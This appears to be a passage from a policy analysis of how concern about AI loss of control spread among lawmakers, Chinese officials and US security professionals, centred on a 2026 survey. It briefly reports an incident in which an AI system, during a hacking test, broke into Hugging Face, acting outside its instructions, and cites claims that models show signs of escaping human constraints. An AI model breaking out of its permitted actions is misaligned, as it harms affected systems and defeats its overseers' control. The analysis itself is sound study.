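In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, *AISN #81*, described a surge of public attention. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, although he considered current models low-risk.

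Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same month. According to a November article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Most policies borrowed from nonproliferation aim to keep a technology from the wrong users, but this bill would stop everyone from building superintelligent systems.

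In November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

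All three raised loss of control directly, and they came after the summer's incidents, as we would expect if something other than the focus on misuse had prompted the discussion. The Qiushi essay would be hard to trace to American hearings about chatbots and terrorists. But none of the three came from the Western security community. They show that the subject had become hard for security analysts to miss, but not what the analysts thought of it.

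### A survey of security professionals

The *AI Risk Barometer* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) notes that there was little research on what security professionals thought about advanced AI when IST started its survey project in October 2025. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

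| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it among the top three AI threats to US security? | Misuse by adversaries 72%; automated disinformation 51%; security flaws in AI systems 39%; people gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents chose at least 10% |
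| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most respondents chose less than 1% |

Misuse ranked first by a wide margin, with 72 per cent of respondents putting it among their top three threats, but many were still concerned about control, and 39 per cent chose gradually ceding agency to AI. These figures add up to 111 per cent, so at least 11 per cent of respondents must have chosen both. The 39 per cent may not measure concern about loss of control very well, because gradually ceding agency is a milder idea than AI systems acting against the people responsible for them.

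The answers also suggest that many respondents no longer equate loss of control with extinction. Their median estimate of the chance of AI operating outside human control was one in three, yet most put the chance of extinction below one in a hundred. They may have been thinking of incidents that do serious damage but eventually end, the kind security agencies are used to planning for. Several wrote that no framework existed for acting on a warning sign.

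*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, misreports the main figure as 33 per cent of respondents expecting AI to escape control. That figure was the median probability respondents gave, and their answers varied enormously. More usefully, the release notes that strong support for AI rules in the anonymous answers had not led to public calls for them. If analysts are equally reticent about loss of control, their published work understates their concern.

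IST found its respondents through professional contacts and their recommendations, so people who already cared about AI risk were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on loss of control, supported the project. Only 25 respondents answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, so the 70 per cent who thought AI was raising the risk of biological weapons, or soon would, were fewer than 20 people.

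Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili explaining that the survey opened just after the launch of Claude Mythos and closed just before the Hugging Face incident became public. The respondents were therefore worried about loss of control before the summer's best-known example of it. But there is no similar survey from 2022, so nobody can say how many of them held this view before they heard about AI and biological weapons.

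### How far does the evidence separate the hypotheses?

The strongest versions of the open-door and crowding-out hypotheses look wrong. ControlAI's supporters didn't need to be introduced to loss of control through terrorism, and the survey's respondents could rank misuse first and still give loss of control a substantial probability. Weaker versions are much harder to tell apart because several possible causes coincided between 2023 and 2026, when officials took up misuse, models improved quickly and donors paid for work on both dangers. The Future of Life Institute, for example, funded both IST's survey and a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and biology. An analyst who attended events on biology in 2025 and loss of control in 2026 might seem to support the open-door hypothesis, even if they went to both only because the same sponsor invited them.

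The causes also affected one another. The Hugging Face break-in counts as an accident, so it is evidence for causes other than concern about misuse. But without years of that concern, OpenAI might not have run the hacking test that led to the break-in, and officials would then have lacked their clearest example of AI acting outside its instructions.

The evidence for the open-door hypothesis is stronger for hacking than for biology. Mitre spoke to a cybersecurity subcommittee, RAND's exercise began with a cyberattack, and Sobel attached his amendment to a cybersecurity bill. After the break-in, a cybersecurity subcommittee questioned OpenAI. A practical reason for the difference is that an AI system can break into a computer by itself, while making a virus still requires someone or something to do the laboratory work. Officials who already fear AI-assisted hackers need only imagine an AI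 system carrying out the same attack on its own. There are fewer signs of biosecurity organisations moving from misuse to loss of control, though SecureBio has begun to warn that the summer's hacking incidents could have a biological equivalent.

Even the cybersecurity connection was not enough to get loss of control into the White House's order of June 2026.
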